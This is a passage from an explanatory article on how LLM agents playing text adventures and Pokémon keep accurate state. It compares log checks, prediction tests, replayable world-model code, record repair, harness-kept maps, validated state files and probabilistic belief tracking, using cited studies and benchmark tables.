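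The check depends on errors showing up quickly. In browsing, 97% of first visible errors appeared in the first step after compaction, and in coding, 88% appeared within three steps. But if a Pokémon summary leaves out a guard's request, the omission might do no harm for hundreds of turns, so the agent's next few steps would give the judge no reason to look for it. Like *RECAP*'s training signal, the method doesn't catch false beliefs that the agent held before compaction.

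### Predicting the result before acting

The log can't settle claim 6, that the key opens the shed, because the agent has never tried it. The agent has to try the key, and a prediction check makes the result harder to misread. Before acting, the agent writes down what it expects to observe if the claim is true and what it expects if the claim is false. It then acts, compares the result with both predictions and revises the claim. If the agent had written "if nothing happens, the key probably belongs elsewhere" and the key then failed, it could still blame the rust, but it would have to go against its earlier entry.

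Some actions test a claim much better than others. Let $C$ be the claim, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid o)}{P(\text{not } C \mid o)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(o \mid C, a)}{P(o \mid \text{not } C, a)}$$

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence. If it is 1, the result of the action is no evidence for or against the claim. For a failed attempt with the key, the fraction was 0.3, which lowered the agent's confidence from 90% to 73%.

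Gemini's search for the TEA was a much weaker test. Suppose it was 90% sure that the item existed and thought it equally likely to be in any of 40 buildings. Searching one building without finding the TEA gives a fraction of $39/40$, which lowers its confidence only to 89.8%. After ten such buildings, it would still be 87% sure. Offering the guard a drink from the vending machine would have been a far better test, because he would have accepted it, which would have refuted the claim at once.

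In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built an agent from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to play Minesweeper, Frozen Lake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and Sokoban (pushing a box to a target). The agent started without the rules. On each turn, it predicted in words what every available action would lead to, then chose the best action. Every five games, it reread a record of its play and rewrote its list of rules. It also kept a separate list of strategies. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, basing the reward on whether it won.

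The agent's success rate peaked at 54% in Minesweeper and reached 97% in Frozen Lake and 84% in Sokoban. The untrained model scored 26% in Minesweeper even with the correct rules, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written rules, because the agent's model had also been trained. In a more informative Minesweeper comparison, an agent that wrote its rules only once improved at first and then got worse, while one that kept revising them continued to improve.

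The agent revised its rules from a record of states, actions and rewards that did not include its predictions, so it could not directly compare what it had expected with what happened. For example, it wrote in its Minesweeper rules that a won board has no covered cells left, but a player wins by uncovering only the safe cells, so the mines stay covered. If the agent had recorded this as a prediction, its first win would have refuted it.

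Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, make the comparison an explicit step. Their agent predicts the result of each action. When the result differs, or when something unknown affects its next decision, it writes a hypothesis of the form

$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y$$

which means that if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, it will observe $Y$. It can keep several competing hypotheses. Experiments use up the agent's limited moves, so it runs one only if the result could change a decision and no established rule already answers the question.

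Before each experiment, the agent decides which results would count for and against the hypothesis. A test is inconclusive if the condition did not hold or the result was ambiguous. The event that suggested a hypothesis is never enough evidence for it, and a hypothesis becomes a rule only after enough separate tests, across enough objects and episodes, support it. Later counterexamples can narrow or remove the rule. Under this procedure, the note "All movement directions fail", which misled Hu's local model, could not have become a rule from a few blocked moves.

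In the household game ALFWorld, an agent without learned rules held a mug and tried to cool it with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent did not finish the task. An agent with learned rules finished it in ten decisions because it had already learned, from earlier tasks with bread and lettuce, that it must stand at the open fridge to cool something. Learned rules raised the success rate with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.5% to 66.4%.

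A second test measured how the agent handled stale rules. In a grid world with a locked door and three keys, a different key began to work after 20 of 40 episodes, without announcement. The table shows success rates with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Version of the game | No learned rules: before the change | After | Learned rules: before the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0% | 0% | 62% | 95% |
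| An unlocked door needs a second, empty-handed action to open | 2% | 0% | 78% | 82% |
| Control, with fewer surprises | 48% | 50% | 83% | 78% |

The researchers had used the first two versions during development, but the gap was similar on new layouts, 69.6% versus 1.3%. Without experiments, the agent did no better than one without learned rules.

The method suits rules that recur, such as how fridges work. A game summary also contains many facts that come up only once, such as which lock a particular key fits. The agent cannot collect evidence for these across episodes, but a single clear test is usually enough.

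### Replaying the log in a program

An agent can test its whole account of a game at once if it writes the account as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes such an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games without instructions. The agent writes Python code that predicts how the game responds to each action. A checking program then replays every recorded action in this code and compares the predicted screens with the real ones, cell by cell.

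This log check is stricter than looking for a source for each sentence, because the code has to reproduce everything on the recorded screens. A second tool carries out plans in the real game, compares the prediction with the screen after every action, and stops the plan if they differ. This game check needs no extra moves, because the agent would make those moves anyway. *Mind-Studio* (2026) applies a similar idea to Atari games, comparing the screen that a program predicts several steps ahead with the real one, pixel by pixel.

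In a later study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared this approach with an agent that described the game in text and did not have to maintain a program and check it by replay. Both agents could write and run code. They played 25 public games once in each setting. The score, out of 100, combines the levels completed with the number of actions taken relative to human players.

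| Model and reasoning effort | Text account | Program with replay | Cost of replay version relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 39.2 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 53.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 65.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 74.8 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | 99.0 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | 98.8 | 3.4 times |

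The replay version scored higher every time, but replay may not explain the whole difference, because this version also received ready-made templates and repeated prompts to simplify its code. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a version that had the simplification prompts but no replay or templates came within 0.6 to 8.6 points of it. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with a text account alone.

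A program can pass every replay and still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried. For example, a program for the small adventure could contain the rule that the key opens the shed, which none of the six recorded steps would test. Replay also doesn't prevent an agent from getting stuck on a bad idea. In one game, GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 with replay and 90.6 with a text account, which Rodionov attributes to tunnel vision in that run.

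### Finding and repairing the record behind a plan

Long summaries contain more claims than an agent can practically test. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the claims that matter for the next action. The study uses coding agents rather than game-playing agents, but it isolates the effect of a single false record unusually well.

GPT-5.6 Sol first attempted 150 tasks in which one stored record was correct, corrupted or missing, while the rest of the memory and the starting conditions stayed the same. The agent had to carry out an operation in 125 tasks and stop safely in the other 25. The last row shows the results when StateWise started from the corrupted record.

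| Record | Correct and safe outcome, all tasks | Operation completed correctly, where required | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the false record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the lost performance, because the agent also needed the correct information. This seriously limits methods that only delete false records. The agent did better with StateWise than with the correct record, so repairing the record cannot be StateWise's only benefit. It also reviews other records, can ask the developer questions, and checks the new plan before carrying it out.

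The method runs when an agent proposes an action that would change something. Let $P$ be the planner, $T$ the task, $S$ the records it has retrieved, and $I_r(S)$ the same records with record $r$ changed or removed. The record is critical to the proposed action $a$ if

$$P(T, I_r(S)) \neq a$$

Suppose an agent plans to overwrite a shared branch of a code repository because its notes list the branch as unprotected. The note is critical if changing it would change the plan. StateWise checks the branch's actual status without changing anything. If the note is wrong, StateWise corrects it, keeps the old version as history, and has the agent plan again. StateWise prompts a person for facts that only a person can supply, such as what the developer wants.

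In the small adventure, an agent could apply the same test to its summary. If it removed "the key opens the shed", it would no longer plan to use the key there, so it should check that claim before acting. Removing the claim that the Kitchen is north of the Hall would not change that plan, so checking it can wait.

Reminding the agent to refresh its information was much less effective than StateWise. On a second set of 150 tasks with false records, Peng and colleagues gave the agent this reminder but let it decide what to inspect. It refreshed its information in 105 cases and reached a correct outcome in 42.0% of all tasks, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. CRITIC, an existing method in which the model corrects itself using feedback from tools, reached 48.0%.

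Correcting the stored record also helped the agent complete later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation between tasks and kept only the memory. After an initial false record, the agent completed all three later tasks in 90.6% of sequences with StateWise and in none without it.

These tests made repair easier in some ways. Each case had one planted defect, simulated developers answered the questions, and the agent could usually look up the truth without side effects. Some checks in games, such as opening the inventory, also have no side effects, but an agent may have to use a key to find out whether it fits.

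### Critic models

A critic is a model that reviews another model's play. In the Gemini harness, a second instance of Gemini acted as a critic every 25 turns to point out hallucinations, but Google says the critic also contributed to the agent's fixations.

A critic that reads the same poisoned context as the player is likely to repeat the errors in it. If the goals and summaries all mention the TEA, and the guard's original words are no longer in the context, the critic has no evidence that the item doesn't exist in the game. It may suggest a more systematic search. Its advice then enters the context too, where it looks like independent support for the claim that the item exists.

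Such a critic can still notice repetition without knowing the actual game state, as Claude's critic did at Mt. Moon. The critic was later removed from Claude's harness, and Opus 4.7 finished the game without it.

Giving the critic independent evidence should help more than asking it to be skeptical. Chen, Pan and colleagues used the agent's own model as the judge by default. This judge improved results because it saw steps the agent had taken without the new summary. Two smaller models, with two and three billion parameters, also raised coding success by 4.8 to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary compaction.

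However, a checker with good evidence can still make results worse. In Source-Judged Compaction, the summariser's own model received the same kind of evidence as Jev, but checking with it gave worse results than not checking in three of four settings. When Min and Chen repeated the same requests five times, it also changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

### One pass over the small adventure

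The agent in the small adventure is in the Garden after step 6, with the key and the original summary. It can check the three doubtful claims by searching its log once and making one move.

| Claim | Check | Result | Revised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. The trapdoor is open. | Search the log for "trapdoor" | "It is locked." | The trapdoor was locked at step 4, when I tried it without the key. |
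| 6. The key opens the shed. | The log has no answer, so try the key on the shed | "Nothing happens." | I tried the key on the shed once and nothing happened. Not tried on the trapdoor. |
| 5. A cellar lies below the trapdoor. | The log has no answer, and the trapdoor is locked | No test possible yet | There may be a cellar below the trapdoor. Unverified. |

The new entries suggest a different plan, which is to go back to the Kitchen and try the key on the trapdoor.

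Before using the key again, the agent writes, "If the key fits, the trapdoor will open. If not, it will stay locked." The trapdoor opens, but the key snaps in the lock, so the agent also has to correct its entry about holding the key. It can now climb down and replace claim 5 with a description of what it finds there.

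## Keeping state outside the model's own prose

Log checks and game checks correct an account after the model has written it. A developer can also prevent some false entries by having ordinary code write part of the account or by limiting the form in which the model writes it. In the mildest version, code maintains only the map, and the model still writes the summaries as before. In the strictest, the model receives a list of probabilities and cannot see the log.

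### Maps that the harness keeps

According to Google, the harness in Gemini Plays Pokémon kept a map for the model, storing each tile once the player had explored it. It labelled each tile by type, such as water, grass, a tree the player can cut down or a floor tile that spins the player around. The types came from the game's memory, not from the model's reading of the screen. The harness also marked the points that lead to other maps and counted the visits to each tile. The model received all this as structured text that covered only the explored tiles.

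Such a map rules out most of the errors models make when mapping a text adventure from their own moves. A failed move cannot add a false connection, because the player's position is also read from the game's memory. Two corridors that look alike have different coordinates, so the model cannot merge them by mistake. A stuck agent can also use the visit counts to see which places it has neglected. Claude's notes had roughly the opposite effect around Mt. Moon, where viewers saw it return to the places its notes mentioned most.

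But a map of tiles cannot record what a guard wants. Gemini's false belief about the TEA was in its summaries and goals, and an accurate map did not contradict it. The map could even have helped the agent search for the TEA more thoroughly.

The model also still had to plan its routes. The instance of Gemini that found paths was prompted to simulate a path-finding algorithm in its reasoning and check the route against the map. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro found its way through long mazes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, could not plan routes that long and often failed to find simpler ones. An accurate map was not enough for Flash, or for the bomb-defusing teams on large maps.

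### A state summary in every reply

*Stuck in the Maze*, a developer's blog post from 2026, describes a lighter version of the same idea for Zork. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 4 26B, played the game using Jericho, the software behind the MANGO maps. At first, the developer used a fixed prompt template that explained how to perceive the game, reason about it and act. With this template, the models often wrote their tool calls as plain text, so the commands never reached the game.

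The developer moved the information from the template into the tool's replies. After every command, the tool returned the game's text, the current location, the inventory, the score and a list of valid actions. The developer also added a "thought" field to the tool call, where the model could reason before acting. The post presents these changes as the fix for the unexecuted commands.

The models still played Zork poorly. Most runs ended with 0 or 10 of the 350 points. One reached 35 points in 49 moves, which the developer calls a lucky outlier. In another run, the agent found a jewelled egg, one of the game's treasures, and threw it down a grating. In the maze, it walked in circles for more than ten moves without dropping anything to mark a room. The thought field was also new, and the post has no separate scores with and without the state summary, so the experiment cannot show what the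 summary contributed.

A summary like this prevents false claims about the present. An agent that has dropped its lantern can see at the next move that the lantern is no longer in its inventory. But to get through the maze, the agent needs a record of the past, including which exits it has tried and where they led. If the harness identifies the current location only by name, every room in the maze looks the same. Jericho can read the game's internal state, so a harness could number each room and list the exits already tried there. The developer plans to add maps that the agent can query.

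The list of valid actions may also reveal answers. Suppose the small adventure's harness lists only commands that would have an effect. If "unlock trapdoor with key" is on the list and "unlock shed with key" is not, the agent can settle claim 6 without making a move. This improves the agent's account, even though the agent did not work out the answer itself.

### Changes that code checks

In a third design, the model proposes changes to the state, and code determines whether they are stored. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes such a design for games in which the language model runs the world for a human player, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. These games have no separate program that holds the true state, so nothing stops the model from narrating that the player walks through a locked gate.

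Huang and colleagues store the world as a collection of structured files, with entries for towns, characters, quests and the player. The files count as the true state, and the prose only describes it. Each turn has four stages:

1. **Plan.** Code selects the parts of the state that are relevant to the player's action and puts them in the model's input.
2. **Diff.** The model writes the narration and a separate list of proposed changes to the files.
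3. **Validate.** Code checks that each change has the right format, that whoever proposed it has permission to make it, and that it follows the rules of the game.
4. **Apply.** Code saves the valid changes together and adds the turn to an event record.

In their example, the player enters a tavern. The narration mentions the smell of ale and a barkeep wiping a glass, but the list of changes contains only the player's move from the town square to the tavern. The change passes because the new position has the right format, players may change their own position, and no rule restricts entry to a public tavern. The event record stores who acted, what changed, and a hash (a short code computed from the files) of the world before and after. Replaying the recorded changes from the beginning restores any earlier state.

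Unlike compaction, which rewrites the whole account, this approach leaves each entry as it is until someone proposes a change to it. In the simple model of loss, the 5% chance of losing each true entry at every rewrite falls to zero. But a false entry also stays until something corrects it. The model sees only a limited selection of entries on each turn, so a fact can be in the files but missing from its input.

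An agent that plays someone else's game could use the same procedure, but validation would guarantee less. In Huang and colleagues' system, an accepted change is true because the files define the world. In the small adventure, the agent's files would only describe a world that the game program controls. The table shows a possible validator that requires each entry to cite a supporting reply from the game. The last row adds an invented gardener who lies to the player.

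| Proposed entry | Reply cited | Validator's decision | In the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's location: Garden | "Garden." | Accept | True |
| Trapdoor: open | "It is locked." | Reject | False |
| Key opens: shed | None | Reject | False |
| Below the trapdoor: cellar | None | Reject | True |
| Cellar: flooded | "The cellar is flooded," the gardener tells you. | Accept | False |

The validator catches the false claim about the trapdoor, but it also rejects a correct guess and accepts a character's lie. A separate field for guesses would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require a rule that distinguishes what the game shows from what its characters say, and the developer would have to think of that rule in advance.

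Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in their system. Over a 24-turn session, one character's missing finger kept switching between the left and right hand because the files had no field for it. The validator also does not check the narration, so the player can read something that conflicts with the files.

There is not yet good evidence of how much the design helps. About five people tested it informally over three months. The researchers picked 15 episodes from its play history as illustrations, including one in which a named character or object came up again after sixteen turns. They also ran a pilot comparing the design with a plain language model and with the same model given the state files on each turn. The pilot covered only one to three scenes, and the judging model's scores varied too much to estimate an effect.

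### Beliefs with verbal certainty

A field such as "trapdoor: open" is as flat a statement as the sentence it replaces. Agent-BRACE avoids this by marking how certain each claim is. Singh and colleagues built it from two copies of a small language model. In the notation of the game loop, with $G$ for the goal, they compute

$$m_t = U(G, m_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad a_t = \pi(G, m_t, o_t)$$

The first copy updates the list of claims, and the second chooses an action. Neither reads the full history, so the input stays about the same length throughout the game. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.

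In the small adventure, the agent could write "the rusty key opens the shed (probable)". When the key fails, it could change the label to "unlikely" and try the trapdoor.

The researchers first trained the belief model on examples from GPT-5.4 mini and then trained both copies together with reinforcement learning. The policy's reward depends only on whether it completes the game. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, or zero if the format is wrong. Two scores assess the claims, one reflects success in the game, and one rewards using the full range of labels. That last score should discourage the model from calling everything certain, but it also penalises a list in which every claim really is certain. The share of "confirmed" claims still rose from 21% to 52% during play.

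The tests used three kinds of TextWorld game. In Quest, the agent explores rooms and solves puzzles with objects. In Treasure, it searches a maze for a particular object. In Cooking, it finds and cooks food. All the trained agents learned only from Quest. For Agent-BRACE, training games lasted at most 15 turns and test games up to 100.

The table shows success rates in percent. Direct-Action is a model trained to output actions directly, while ReAct writes out its reasoning before each action. MEM1 keeps a compact running memory, and PABU keeps a record of its progress and selected past events.

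| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B: Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Qwen3-4B: Quest | Treasure | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Direct-Action | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| ReAct, trained | 46.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 13.0 |
| MEM1 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 |
| PABU | 73.0 | 72.5 | 33.0 | 82.2 | 73.5 | 32.5 |
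| Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 |

Agent-BRACE had the highest average with both models, 13.3 points above the next best agent with Qwen2.5-3B and 5.3 points with Qwen3-4B. In Cooking with Qwen3-4B, however, Direct-Action did better than Agent-BRACE, and the untrained model did about as well. On ALFWorld, the household environment, Agent-BRACE beat the best baseline trained with reinforcement learning by 2.85 points.

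Singh and colleagues conclude from the gap between Agent-BRACE and MEM1 that summaries discard important information. The comparison is weak evidence. With Qwen3-4B, MEM1 scored 10.0% in Cooking, far below the untrained model's 69.5%, so it seems to have failed at this kind of game for reasons that need not apply to summaries in general. Agent-BRACE also runs two trained models on every turn. In a more direct test, they used a less expressive set of labels and performance fell, which suggests that the degrees of certainty are useful in themselves.

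### Beliefs updated by Bayes' rule

In Agent-BRACE, a language model still decides how much each observation should change a label. In the Belief-State Engine, a program does this. As well as the probability of each possible state, Chattopadhayay and Halder give it a description of how the world behaves. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, it updates the probabilities in two steps:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

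$$b_{\text{new}}(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} P(o \mid s'', a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

The first step predicts which states the action may have led to. The second applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers that of the others.

Suppose the agent in the small adventure wakes up in a room called "Hall". The house has one Hall downstairs and another upstairs, and the agent considers them equally likely. It hears dripping water. A player in the downstairs Hall hears this with probability 0.8, and a player upstairs with probability 0.2. The agent has not moved, so only the second step matters:

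$$P(\text{downstairs}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The upstairs Hall has the remaining 0.2 probability. A written summary might read "I am in the downstairs Hall", which would be wrong one time in five.

The agent now tries to climb a shaky ladder in the dark. From the downstairs Hall, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, and upstairs the command does nothing. The game does not reveal the result. Before the next observation, the probabilities are

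$$\bar b(\text{downstairs}) = 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2 \qquad \bar b(\text{upstairs}) = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$$

If the agent hears dripping again, both products in Bayes' rule are 0.16, so each Hall has a probability of 0.5. Without the prediction step, the program would ignore the climb and put the probability of the downstairs Hall at 0.94. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that they accidentally left the prediction step out of the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper.

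The language model chooses an action from the probabilities alone, without access to the log. Chattopadhayay and Halder withhold the log so that its wording cannot influence the choice, since two logs can contain the same evidence and still lead a language model to different actions. If the description of the world is right, the best action depends only on the probabilities, so in principle the model does not need the log. The model may still choose a worse action.

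They tested the engine on Tiger, a standard problem in which the agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors, and on a simulated attack on a computer network. They compared it with four language model agents and two planning algorithms, QMDP and POMCP. One of the language model agents kept its beliefs in ordinary language, to test whether any record of beliefs would help or only one with probabilities. With the engine, agents earned higher returns, had better-calibrated beliefs and made more consistent decisions. The results held with an open-weight model.

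These tasks suit the engine because the researchers can give it a correct model of the environment. Someone starting a new game has no such model. The list of possible states can also leave out the true one, which then has a probability of zero that Bayes' rule can never raise. Suppose a developer who remembers FireRed builds an engine for Pokémon Blue and lists 40 buildings where the TEA might be. Each failed search would raise the probability of the other buildings, but the engine would never assign any probability to the game having no TEA.

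The number of states is another problem. MANGO's map of Zork I has 84 locations. If the game had only 20 movable objects, and each could be in any location or in the player's hands, there would be

$$84 \times 85^{20} \approx 3 \times 10^{40}$$

possible states, without counting locked doors or living trolls. A program could track each object separately, but it would then lose the connections between facts. In the small adventure, separate probabilities could make it 90% likely that the key opens the shed and 90% likely that it opens the trapdoor, even if the key fits only one lock. Agent-BRACE's labels have the same limitation.

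### What developers have to supply

All these designs depend on someone deciding in advance what the agent should keep track of. Gemini's harness needed a list of tile types, the game master's files need fields, and the Belief-State Engine needs the possible states. Agent-BRACE is the most flexible, because its belief model writes its own claims within categories such as location and inventory. Removing these categories lowered its performance only slightly. Singh and colleagues leave to future work how an agent could find suitable categories on its own in an open-ended environment.

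Reading the true state from memory requires access to the running game, which an emulator provides. An agent that uses someone else's website, or plays an online game whose state is on a remote server, sees only what the program shows it. Its harness can still build a map or an inventory from these observations, but the code that interprets them can be wrong, as when the Pac-Man harness recorded a wall as floor.

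If the harness supplies the player's position, the map and the inventory, finishing the game does not show that the model could have kept track of them itself. This matters a great deal to anyone comparing models, and it led to a long dispute about Pokémon. It is less important to someone who only wants the agent to succeed.

### Strong and weak harnesses in Pokémon

When Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, Claude had not yet finished Pokémon Red. Critics objected that Gemini relied heavily on its harness. The harness also changed during the first run. Google reports that Zhang added the tool for boulder puzzles after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and was making slow progress on the rest.

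The strong harness also had a reasonable purpose, since without text from the game's memory, the run might mostly have tested how well Gemini could read the Game Boy's pixels. A strong harness can therefore make a run more informative about planning but less so about perception and memory.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) argues that the early runs could not show which model was better because they used different games, harnesses and measures of success. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had finished a game in 173 hours, GPT-5 had finished one in 6,470 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Victory Road. The paper compares systems on five dimensions: the state the harness supplies, the tools, the memory, the feedback and any additional training of the model.

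They also organised a competition in which the standard task was to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader as quickly as possible. The harness receives screenshots and some data about the player's team, including species, levels and health. It does not receive the items, the Pokémon's moves, the state of puzzles or the positions of moving obstacles, so an agent can still be wrong about what it is carrying.

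The researchers ran five models on their own harness, which had a path-finding program, a knowledge-retrieval tool and specialised agents for battles and puzzles. The table compares two of the models with human players.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Fastest human | 18 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
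| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Sonnet's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest with the same model and harness, so a single Pokémon run is weak evidence. Wall-clock time also depends on how fast a model responds, and therefore doesn't measure reasoning alone.

Karten and colleagues found that none of the 2025 and early 2026 models they tested made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated harness. That finding was soon out of date. In Hu's later FireRed run, Claude Fable 5 won the first gym badge with only screenshots and its own notes.

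Gemini later won with weaker harnesses too. By spring 2026 it had finished Pokémon Blue in a setup that observers considered comparable to Claude's. The harness no longer included the minimap, the ready-made agents for path-finding and boulder puzzles, or the data on which tiles were walkable. Gemini could still use code to find paths, but it had to write the Python scripts itself.

These wins show that later Gemini runs did not need the strong harness. They do not show how much it contributed to the 2025 wins, because the later runs probably also used better models. "Weak" is also relative, since Claude's harness still labelled characters and items on the screen and highlighted the tiles the player could walk on.

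Jev, the model that judged summary entries in Source-Judged Compaction, is an extreme case of outside help. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that it finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of choices. The run relied on game memory, path-finding code and a guide, and Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through dead ends. Mathiesen, the developer, writes on the project page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev knew where to go next only because it had the guide. Mathiesen had a reason to emphasise the guide, since the page also advertises a product that guides users through software, but the claim fits the design of the run.

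Jev's run is evidence that a model can finish Pokémon without keeping its own account of the game, provided that something else keeps one. Claude had to work out where it was, remember what it had tried and decide what to do next, and it often got stuck because it recorded one of these things wrongly. In Jev's run, other software and another model did much of this work. The headline of Downing's article, which contrasts Jev's week with the months that chatbots had spent stuck, is therefore misleading as a comparison of models.

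Even then, the model has to draw the right conclusion from the state it receives. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave Jev the exact cards of both players in a poker hand. Jev held a straight, and its opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. In all five runs, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had left.
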